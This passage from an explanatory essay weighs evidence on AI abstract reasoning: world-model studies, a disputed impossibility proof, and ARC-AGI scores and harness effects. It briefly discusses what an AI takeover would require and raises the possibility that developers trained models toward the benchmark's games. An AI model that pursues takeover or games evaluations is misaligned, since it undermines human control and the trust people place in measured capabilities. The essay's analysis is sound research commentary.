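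The arithmetic is correct, but the assumptions are doubtful. Errors tend to cluster, because a model that misunderstands a problem will go wrong repeatedly. Suppose a model makes an error in 10% of the pieces on one problem in ten, and none on the other nine. Its average error rate is still 1%, but its chance of getting through 1,000 pieces without an error is 90%.

Models can also correct their own errors. If a model corrects a share c of them, the formula becomes (1 − e(1 − c))^n. With e = 1%, a model that corrects 90% of its errors has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 pieces correctly, and one that corrects 99% has a 90% chance. Errors in many pieces also don't affect the result, since a clumsy word in a proof does not make the proof wrong.

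GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on Zero Energy is hard to reconcile with LeCun's objection, because the model must have written many thousands of pieces of text in each run. It could see when a command had failed and try another. Self-correction is less useful when a model relies on the same false belief that caused the error to check its work, which may be why the agents at Hugging Face never corrected their mistake about the scorer.

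The formula applies equally to a person who does a long calculation without checking it and to a model trained entirely by reward, so even if the objection were sound, it would not be specific to text, images or audio. The objection would rule out long tasks but not a short puzzle that requires a new abstraction. It is therefore more relevant to claim A, because a takeover would presumably require a very long plan.

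### Is there a mathematical proof?

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that nobody can feasibly create human-like intelligence by learning from data. If so, better recordings and cleverer networks would make no difference.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about what people do in different situations and can use any machine learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. They also grant that human thought is a form of computation, so some program that behaves like a person must exist, and Ingenia has to find one.

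Let D be the source of Ingenia's examples, each of which pairs a situation s with a behaviour. Let B be the set of all behaviours, and B_s the set of those that a person might show in situation s. Ingenia needs a program A, no longer than some fixed limit, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The left side is the chance that the program's behaviour is one a person might show, and the fraction is the chance that a randomly chosen behaviour would be. If 10 of 1,000 behaviours would be human-like, the fraction is 1%, and the program's chance only has to exceed that by a margin ε. This margin may shrink, but not too quickly, as the complexity of the situations, n, increases. Ingenia's method also needs only a modest chance of finding such a program.

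Even this is intractable, according to van Rooij and colleagues, meaning that the time required quickly becomes impractical as situations get more complex. For example, a method that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30 of them when n is 100. A computer performing a billion billion steps a second would take about 40,000 years to finish.

Their proof relies on another problem that computer scientists already know is intractable. Each example in this problem pairs a string of zeros and ones with a single zero or one. Either a short program can predict that single digit perfectly, or no short program can do noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to find out which. If Ingenia had an efficient learning method, it could solve this problem by being run on the examples and checking whether the resulting program did better than a coin toss. Since the problem is intractable, van Rooij and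 colleagues conclude that Ingenia's method cannot exist. They don't consider the success of current AI a counterexample, because they expect its performance to fall behind as situations get more complex.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) finds a gap in the proof. D, the source of examples, is supposed to describe human behaviour, but the proof requires a method that works for any source a computer can generate efficiently. Some of these sources are hopeless to learn from, such as one that scrambles its input with a cryptographic function. Human behaviour is much more orderly. Recorded chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. A method could therefore learn from human behaviour but fail on the scrambled examples. It would then not solve the intractable problem, so there would be no contradiction.

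He shows the gap by replacing "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs". The mathematics stays the same, so the same proof would show that a network cannot learn to label the pictures in ImageNet, a well-known collection, or even to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Networks have been labelling ImageNet pictures successfully since 2012.

Networks succeed with photographs partly because their design suits photographs. Researchers call this kind of built-in tendency an inductive bias. No bias helps with every possible source of data, but a learner needs only one that suits the data it gets. A proof that networks cannot learn human behaviour would have to show that no feasible bias suits it.

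Someone might try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can carry out scrambling procedures with pen and paper. Guerzhoy replies that if the data include the intermediate steps, the procedure may be much easier to learn. If the data leave out something essential, such as a secret key, nobody could predict the result, and failing to do so would be little evidence about intelligence. He claims only that van Rooij and colleagues have not proved that machines can't learn human-like thought, not that he has proved they can.

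A sound proof would cover much more than claim B, since it would apply to every method of learning from examples of human behaviour. But it would apply only to human-like thought. A system does not have to behave like a person to find a security flaw or design a pathogen, so non-human reasoning could be dangerous even if the theorem were true.

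## Do models learn how the world works, or only rules of thumb?

Arguments about what networks could learn from recorded data don't establish what they do learn. A network that predicts its data well may contain a world model, or it may contain a large collection of rules of thumb that work in familiar cases. Both can perform equally well until conditions change, just as a commuter who has memorised the turns to work gets there as quickly as one who knows the whole city, until a road closes. The difference matters for claim B because abstract reasoning means applying a rule to cases that look new. It also matters for claim A because an AI system that tried to take over would repeatedly face unfamiliar obstacles.

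### The hidden board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Othello-GPT learned to predict a legal next move only from lists of moves such as "F4", without being given the rules or any description of the board.

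After the model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained the model again without any game that began with that move. The error rate was only 0.02%.

As the network processes a list of moves, each of its eight layers produces 512 numbers. To find out what such numbers represent, researchers train a **probe**, a small separate program, to predict some fact from them. Here the probes predicted whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time. Probes of an untrained network of the same design were wrong about 26% of the time, so Othello-GPT must have acquired most of this information in training.

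A probe can mislead, because a network may contain information that has no effect on its output. Researchers can test for an effect with an **intervention**, changing the network's internal numbers and checking how its output changes. Li and colleagues altered the numbers until the probe showed a different disc on one square, then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. In 1,000 positions from possible games, the intervention reduced the average number of wrong predictions from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked just as well in 1,000 positions that no legal game could produce. The network was therefore using the board information to choose its moves.

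The simplest kind of probe, which only adds up the numbers with different weightings, had been wrong at least 20% of the time, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in a complicated form. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda and two colleagues found a simple form by describing each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. A probe can thus miss something because researchers describe it differently from the way the network stores it.

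The Othello-GPT result also extends to other language models. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. Using a method that did not rely on labelled boards, they recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

But the network may not work out the board as a person would. Later researchers found that Othello-GPT uses many local rules, some of which do not always hold. One rule, described in The Gradient, is that B4 is empty if it does not come before A4 in the list of moves. This fails when somebody plays B4 after A4. Many such rules could still produce the right board nearly every time, because where one fails, others may correct it. That would explain how a network could have an accurate board without a general procedure for updating it. It would cope with unusual games only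 if the rules still corrected one another there.

### Good directions from a bad map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, devised stricter tests and tried them on networks trained on routes through Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and computed routes between them as lists of directions such as north or east. One network learned from the shortest routes, another from the shortest routes after street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic, and a third from random routes.

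The networks gave excellent directions. The one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time when given a start and destination that were not paired in its training data. Probes also identified the current intersection in more than 90% of cases.

Almost every turn the networks predicted was possible, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that keeps no record of the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

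Their own tests check directions further ahead. When two routes to the same destination pass through the same intersection, the same directions are possible from there on. The compression score is the share of such cases in which the network accepts the same continuations after both routes. The distinction score covers routes that lead to different situations. Some continuations are possible in one situation but not the other, and the score measures how many of these the network correctly tells apart.

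| Training routes | Next turn is possible | Compression | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, with imitated traffic | about 100% | 5% | 24% |
| Random | about 100% | 50% | about 100% |

The researchers also drew the street map that the third network's directions implied. Some streets had impossible orientations, and some would have needed flyovers above other streets. Occasional errors do not explain this, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to directions from the true map, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

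The faulty map mattered in practice when Vafa and colleagues introduced detours. When they replaced 1% of turns with other possible ones, the share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest routes fell from 99% to 69%. A 40-turn route, for example, would meet at least one detour about a third of the time (1 − 0.99^40), so a single detour may often have been enough to ruin a route. When they replaced 10% of turns, fewer than one route in ten was valid. The network trained on random routes was much more robust, still producing valid routes 74% of the time when three-quarters of its turns were detours.

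Random routes probably helped because they include odd situations that a driver on the shortest route never meets. The same pattern appeared in Othello, where a network trained on random games coped with unexpected moves and one trained on championship games failed immediately. This suggests that good examples alone may not produce a good world model. People tend to publish finished proofs and working programs, which resemble shortest routes. But the internet also contains plenty of failed attempts and corrections, and a model that learns by reward has to recover from its own mistakes.

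Vafa and colleagues found a similar weakness in large language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. For example, one description might put Anna in seat 1 and Ben in seat 2, while another puts Carl in seat 3 and Anna two seats away from him. Both descriptions allow only the same arrangement, so anything that contradicts one also contradicts the other. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but its compression score was 21%. The seven other models had compression scores between 8% and 53%. All of these models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current models, but they show that a model can perform a task perfectly and still give inconsistent answers about the same situation.

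### Accurate orbits without gravity

Kepler could predict where planets would be because he had found that they move in ellipses. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to cannonballs and tides. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law.

They trained a network with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is 1 if predictions are exactly right and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average.) The researchers then gave it a little training on a new task, predicting the force on a planet, which would be easy for anyone who knew Newton's law of gravity. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the positions,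 and the network predicted the rest poorly.

With a larger set of solar systems, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's predictions. Newton's law is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where F is the force, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For five different samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five did not include distance at all. The task was feasible, since a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the right law every time.

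The same study suggests why this happens. Vafa and colleagues took networks that had learned to predict Othello moves and trained them to output the whole board. The networks often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. They had kept what they needed to predict the next move and lost some of the rest. This incomplete knowledge still helped with a new task, judging which player had more discs. A network that had first learned to predict moves was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that had not.

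In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the orbit network failed because of how its data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 segments and given each segment its own symbol. At the start of training, the network represented neighbouring segments as no more related than any other two, so it had to learn from the data which ones were close together. It never learned this accurately, and without accurate distances it could not have worked out gravity.

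Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead and added small random errors during training so that the network learned to correct its mistakes. They then varied how many past positions the network could use. When it had 100, its internal numbers encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it had only two, they encoded the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well.

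A little physics explains the change. Over a short time step,

next position ≈ current position + (current position − previous position) + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms give the point the planet would reach if nothing pulled on it. A network that has only the last two positions can easily calculate these terms, but it has to calculate the pull of gravity to get the rest right. With 100 positions it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve, and this gave better predictions over long periods.

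So a general-purpose network can learn something like Newton's law by prediction alone, but Liu and colleagues had to know which limit to impose. Their task was also easier, because the strength of the sun's gravity was always the same, whereas the masses varied in the original study. Their probes showed that the force could be read from the network's internal numbers, but did not show that the network would use it for a new task, which the original test measured.

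Their result also suggests that the choice between a world model and rules of thumb is too simple. Kepler's ellipses are a compact and accurate account of how planets move, and a network that fits them has learned something general, but it still could not use them to predict the path of a cannonball. A model can therefore generalise well to new cases of the kind it has learned and fail on a different kind of problem.

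### An abstract rule, step by step

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for general rules inside Llama3-70B, a language model with 70 billion weights. Their puzzles resemble the one with letters, numbers and notes but are easier. For example:

lamp, cloud, lamp
seven, fish, seven
river, door, ?

The answer is "river", because the third word repeats the first. In other puzzles, the third word repeats the second. Yang and colleagues chose the words at random, so knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. Llama3-70B was right 95% of the time.

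The network did this with attention heads, components that bring information from earlier words to the word the network is processing. Three groups of heads worked one after another:

1. **Finding the role.** At the second "lamp", heads in the early layers find the matching word and record where it was, which is first in its line. What they pass on is mostly the role "same as the first word", with little about lamps. They do the same at the second "seven".
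2. **Continuing the pattern.** At the question mark, heads in the middle layers look back at the ends of the two complete lines. Both have the role "same as the first word", so these heads predict that role again.
3. **Filling in the word.** Heads in later layers look up which word is first in the unfinished line, and the network answers "river".

Yang and colleagues tested this account by running the network on a second puzzle in which the lines ended in the same words but followed the other rule, such as "cloud, lamp, lamp". They then copied the activity of particular heads from that puzzle into the original one. The answer moved from "river" towards "door", as it should if these heads carry the role of the word "lamp". If they carried only the word itself, the answer should not have changed. The researchers also switched heads off. When they started with the heads they had identified,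 the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. They had to switch off nearly all the other heads in the same layers to get the same effect.

This is the most direct evidence against a strong version of claim B. The network applied a rule to words that had nothing in common with the examples by separating the rule from the words. Gary Marcus, who thinks AI will have to return to explicit symbols, had used the same kind of rule to study seven-month-old babies. The result partly supports him, since the network seems to need something like symbols, but nobody had to build them in.

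The separation was incomplete, because the first two groups of heads also carried some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues think this might explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others. The rules were also about as simple as abstract rules can be. A mechanism for "same as the first word" is much simpler than the reasoning needed to devise a strategy against opponents who adapt, and nobody knows whether networks combine many such mechanisms into something capable of that reasoning.

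### Do text and images lead to the same place?

If language models and vision models both learn how the world works, they might end up with similar representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that this is happening. The researchers found that as language models and vision models get larger, they increasingly represent the same things as similar. They suggest that both are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, and named the idea after Plato, who thought an ideal reality lay behind the one we see.

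Their test used 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, one can list the other pictures that a vision model represents most similarly, do the same for the captions with a language model, and count the items on both lists. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a dog on a beach may be any other dog, so two models can agree without representing the scene in the same detail. A collection with thousands of dogs on beaches would be a harder test of whether they do.

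In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested larger collections and found that the agreement was coarse. As the collection grew, they had to lengthen the lists of neighbours to keep the agreement from collapsing. Agreement also stopped rising with more recent language models, and fell when pictures and captions no longer matched one to one. Text and images seem to lead to the same broad categories but, on this evidence, not to the same detailed picture of the world.

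The method of training may be responsible. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) prove that networks trained to predict abstract descriptions instead of every detail learn the same representation from different kinds of data, up to a rotation that leaves all distances unchanged. The proof assumes that the networks learn from pairs of observations of the same scene. In their experiments, a text network of this kind with 109 million weights matched the representations of image models more closely than any language model they tried, the largest of which had 72 billion. They call predicting the next piece of text a "remarkably inefficient route" to shared representations. LeCun has promoted this alternative for years, so independent tests would be welcome.

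An experiment from November 2026 found a closer connection by using interventions instead of comparing lists. For each word, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) identifies the change in a network's internal numbers that most increases its tendency to produce that word. A single rotation approximately converts one network's changes into another's, even for words the researchers did not use to find it. They took the change for an object's name from a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to the internal numbers for one part of an image in a model that can describe pictures. That model then reported the object in that part of the image and nowhere else. The method also worked on an image classifier that had never learned from text.

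A text-only model therefore represents "dog" in a way that a vision model can use almost directly, which is hard to explain if text teaches only grammar. This result is most useful for answering the worry about grounding. But the experiment dealt with the names of objects, and two networks could represent dogs identically while both being unable to plan a route around a closed road.

### From small networks to the largest models

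Most of these networks were tiny and were trained only on moves, turns or coordinates. It is easier to generalize to large models from their successes than from their failures. If a small network can recover a board from a list of moves, then learning to predict can produce a world model, at least where the data completely determine that world's state. Spiegel objects that written descriptions do not determine the physical world in this way. The Othello results do not address his objection, because a list of Othello moves does determine the board.

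A failure by a small network shows much less, because the network in the orbit study had only numbers to learn from, while a large language model can learn Newton's law from a textbook. But a large model may not recognise when to apply it. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet in each of five solar systems, with ten values of the force in each, but did not say that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other positions were poor. The test was small, and newer models may well do better than these, which date from 2025.

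Small networks are also useful when researchers can check that they work like large ones. Yang and colleagues first found their mechanism in a large model. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) then reported that small networks trained from scratch on an abstract task also developed heads that record a word's role. Researchers can retrain a small network many times with different data to find out what makes such heads appear, which would be far too expensive with a model of 70 billion weights. But the small networks reproduced only some of the large model's features, so researchers still need to test each explanation on the large model.

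## How well do present models do on tests of abstract reasoning?

The best models now give so many right answers that several tests designed to be hard for them are no longer useful. Much of the argument is about how the models get those answers. Companies keep the weights of their leading models secret, so outsiders can't look for internal representations of boards, maps or rules and have to judge the models' reasoning mostly by their answers.

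### Abstraction or recall?

A model may solve a new puzzle without abstract reasoning because its training data included the answer, or included so many puzzles of the same type that the likely rules are familiar. A test of abstraction therefore needs unpublished problems whose rules differ from one another. It should also require no specialist knowledge and leave almost no chance of guessing correctly. For example, a 10 by 10 grid with ten possible colours for each cell has 10^100 possible answers.

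One way to detect recall is to change a familiar problem in ways that should not matter. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple did this in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They took 100 school problems from a well-known collection and made 50 versions of each by changing names and numbers. Scores varied between versions and tended to fall when the numbers changed. In another experiment, they added an irrelevant remark. For example, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are small. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Some models subtracted the small ones and answered 185.

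Adding irrelevant remarks to school maths problems reduced models' accuracy by up to 65%, and the researchers who ran the test suspected that the models were copying steps from their training data instead of reasoning. That was a reasonable explanation for the smallest models, but OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before answering, lost far less accuracy. Some models have also achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the problems are new every year, and they could not have done so just by memorising school problems.

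A second Apple paper caused a bigger argument. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models on puzzles whose difficulty could be raised step by step. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so five discs need 31 moves and ten need 1,023. The models solved small stacks and failed completely on large ones. They also wrote less reasoning as they approached the point of failure, and giving them the solution method hardly helped.

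Alex Lawsen replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which listed Claude as a co-author. He pointed out that the models had to write out every move, 32,767 of them for a stack of 15 discs, and could run out of space. When he asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, models got it right. He also noticed that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that the researchers had marked models wrong for not solving them.

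The mistake about the river crossings is clear, but the lack of space explains only part of the Tower of Hanoi result, because models had already failed at ten discs, where the moves should have fitted. Later in 2025, Meyerson and colleagues, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, divided a 20-disc puzzle into single moves and had copies of a small model vote on each one. The copies got all 1,048,575 moves right. The researchers had supplied the method, though, so the experiment tested whether models could follow a rule reliably. The original study largely tested the same thing, since the Tower of Hanoi is an old puzzle with a published solution. Neither study provides much evidence about whether models can find a rule themselves.

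### Coloured grids

The best-known tests of the ability to find rules are the three versions of ARC-AGI. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published the first in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs all three.

In an **ARC-AGI-1** task, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In one public task, the first grid has green lines on a black background, some of which enclose a black area while others leave a gap. The enclosed areas are yellow in the second grid, so the rule is to fill any area that the green lines completely surround with yellow.

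**ARC-AGI-2** looks the same, but a task may combine several rules or contain symbols that the solver has to interpret. For example, part of the grid might be a key in which a shape with one hole is blue and a shape with two holes is red. The solver has to colour other shapes by counting their holes, although these shapes look nothing like the ones in the key.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, records that two people attempted the original private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public attempted each task, and the foundation kept only tasks that at least two of them had solved. Humans can therefore solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 when their results are combined, but one person could score much less.

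Language models did very poorly on these tasks for years. GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. Scores then rose suddenly, first on ARC-AGI-1 and later on ARC-AGI-2.

| Test | Date | System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3-preview | 75% | $200 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3-preview with more computing power | 88% | over $1,000 |
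| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.49 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | – |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | Best models | about 3% | – |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | A program built on Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | – |
| ARC-AGI-2 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI's figure) | 95.0% | – |

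Falling costs are some evidence that models don't pass by brute force alone. Brute force was a fair description of o3-preview, whose score rose from 75% to 88% when OpenAI spent at least five times as much per task. But according to figures in *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum post, Gemini 3 Pro reached the same 75% eleven months later for about 1/400 of the price. Money mattered even less in the foundation's 2025 contest for independent teams. ARC Prize reports that the winner scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 per task.

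### Games without instructions

For the third version, ARC Prize replaced the grids with simple video games. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) introduced the format with three games that summer, and the full set of 135 followed in March 2026. The player is not told the rules or the goal and has to work them out by trying actions and watching what changes. In tu93, for example, the player has to find a way through a maze, deal with guards and, later, avoid moving patrols.

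The score depends on efficiency as well as success. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula used at launch for each level a model completes:

score = (h / a)², but never more than 1

Here a is the number of actions the model took, and h is the number taken by the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. A model that needs twice as many actions as that person scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count more toward the total score. Thinking between actions does not lower the score.

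People and machines are therefore scored on different scales. The 100% figure for people means only that they finish the games. Under the formula used for models, an ordinary player who needed one and a half times as many actions as the second-best would get just 44%. Low scores can thus exaggerate a model's weakness, but this does not explain the first results. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led at launch with 0.37%, and after the foundation revised its paper the top score was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize planned to stop models after five times as many actions as people needed, which would make any completed level worth at least 4%. A model averaging 0.37% would therefore have left more than nine-tenths of the levels unfinished, after weighting.

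Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of games, again rose very fast. The blogger Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* lists scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Alberto correctly predicted that models would master the games by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on one version of the test and 99.9% on another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

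GPT-6 Astra also learned faster than most people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions for each level among those who finished. The model needed fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize found that models either fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, play about as efficiently as people. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games.

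OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts it five points above GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' own index, behind only Claude Fable 5.2. The index also includes tests of physics, scientific research and factual knowledge, so the higher score may not reflect better abstract reasoning.

### One model, two scores

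The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from the **harness**, the software that connects a model to a task. It shows the model what has happened, passes the model's actions to the task and controls how much of the earlier work stays in the model's input.

ARC Prize's Standard harness discards a model's chain of thought after each action, so the model can carry forward only any notes it has written. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's reasoning from one action to the next and replaces older parts of the record with a summary when it gets too long. OpenAI designed both features for its customers in general, not for these games.

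ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses and varied its reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

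Memory mattered more than reasoning effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the model scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The adapter runs were also cheaper, presumably because the model did not have to keep working out the same things.

OpenAI had complained about this in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official list got past the first level. With the two memory features, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 38.3% overall with these features, compared with the official 7.8%. That is nearly five times as high, rather than the three times in OpenAI's title,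 so the two figures may come from different sets of games.

Whether a harness is fair depends on what it contains. Researchers at Duke University and ARC Prize gave Claude Opus 4.6 a harness written by hand for one game. The model scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so most of the reasoning was in the harness. Chollet rejects such harnesses but accepts general settings that every customer can use, if the developer reports them and the cost.

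Both of GPT-6 Astra's scores are useful. The Standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions, so 62.7% is the figure to compare with 30.2% for Opus 5 or 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Many news reports, including The Next Web's, instead compared 99.9% with 7.8%, which made the jump between OpenAI's two models look larger than it was. But the 99.9% score is the better guide to what a model could do as an agent, because people using an agent for serious work wouldn't wipe its memory after every action, and the adapter contains none of the games' rules.

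ARC Prize does not regard even a score of 99.9% as proof of general intelligence. The games always respond the same way to the same action, and each has a fixed goal. This matters for claim A because the opponents in a takeover would adapt, while a patrol in tu93 never learns anything about the player.

### Right answers and wrong rules

A solver can find the right answer with the wrong rule. Suppose the answer in every example is the top shape, which is also the largest. "Keep the top shape" and "keep the largest shape" both give the right answer until a puzzle has a top shape that isn't the largest.

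In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues tested whether models solve puzzles with the intended rule or with a shortcut. They used ConceptARC, a collection of 480 relatively easy puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI-1, each about one of 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside, or top and bottom. They asked models including o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for a completed grid and the rule in words. They then judged whether each rule was wrong, right in the intended way, or a shortcut that fitted the examples by accident, and compared the models' rules with rules that people had written.

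The models received each puzzle either as text, with a digit for each colour, or as a picture, and they failed differently on each. With text, the best models produced about as many correct grids as people did, but their rules were more often shortcuts than people's were. Some rules depended on the size of the digits, which were only labels for colours. Accuracy alone therefore made the models look better at abstraction than they were.

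When the puzzles were presented as images, the models got far fewer grids right. But a substantial share of their rules captured the intended concept, and they often couldn't apply a rule they had stated correctly. A model might state that the enclosed area should be filled and then colour the wrong cells. Accuracy alone therefore understated the models' abstract reasoning. A low score on a visual puzzle can result from poor visual perception, so it is weak evidence for claim B unless somebody has also checked the model's rules.

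These models are from the first half of 2025, and the share of shortcuts may well be lower in newer models. Shortcuts are also less likely to succeed in ARC-AGI-3's games. A player has to use the same rule for many actions and then combine it with new rules at later levels, so a rule that was right by accident is likely to fail.

GPT-6 Astra's notes suggest that it usually had the right rules. It wrote them in a sort of algebra, recording where each object was and which actions had to come in which order. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" as a plan to lengthen one mechanism and shorten another. In a separate experiment where it could run code, it built a program for each game. For tu93 it started with a program for finding a way through the maze, added others for fights and moving patrols, and wrote one that checked its predictions against what happened. These programs are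 close to a world model in the sense of the Othello and Manhattan studies, except that anyone can read them. However, ARC Prize chose these examples because they were striking, whereas Beger and colleagues judged the rules systematically.

### Have the models practised?

ARC Prize reports official scores only for tasks that it has not published. The private tasks never leave its control, but it has to send the "semi-private" ones to the companies' servers to test their models, so these could conceivably leak. Even without a leak, a company could gain an advantage by training its model on the public tasks or on thousands of similar ones that it writes itself.

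In 2025, ARC Prize found evidence that Gemini 3 Deep Think had learned about ARC's format from its training data. ARC Prize gave the model grids in which digits stood for colours, without mentioning ARC or saying which digit meant which colour. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta. Those are the colours ARC uses, and the match could have come only from the training data. This does not mean the model had seen the answers.

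It is also unclear whether better reasoning explains Opus 5's jump to 30.2%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize credited the model with better logical reasoning. But Anthropic developed it after the games became public, and could have trained it on similar games, with rewards for exploring, finding rules and recovering from mistakes. Anthropic has not explained the improvement. Developers of earlier models also had some opportunity to prepare, because the three preview games had made the format known in 2025.

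The best check is a test that no company has had reason to prepare for. Guanghan Ning keeps a private set of puzzle games called Witness, on which Opus 5 scored 43.4. This was statistically level with Fable 5 and with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, although Opus 5 was well ahead of Fable 5 on ARC-AGI-3. Its gain over Opus 4.8 was also much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before making a move, so it must have recognised the type of puzzle rather than discovered the rules by exploring. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.

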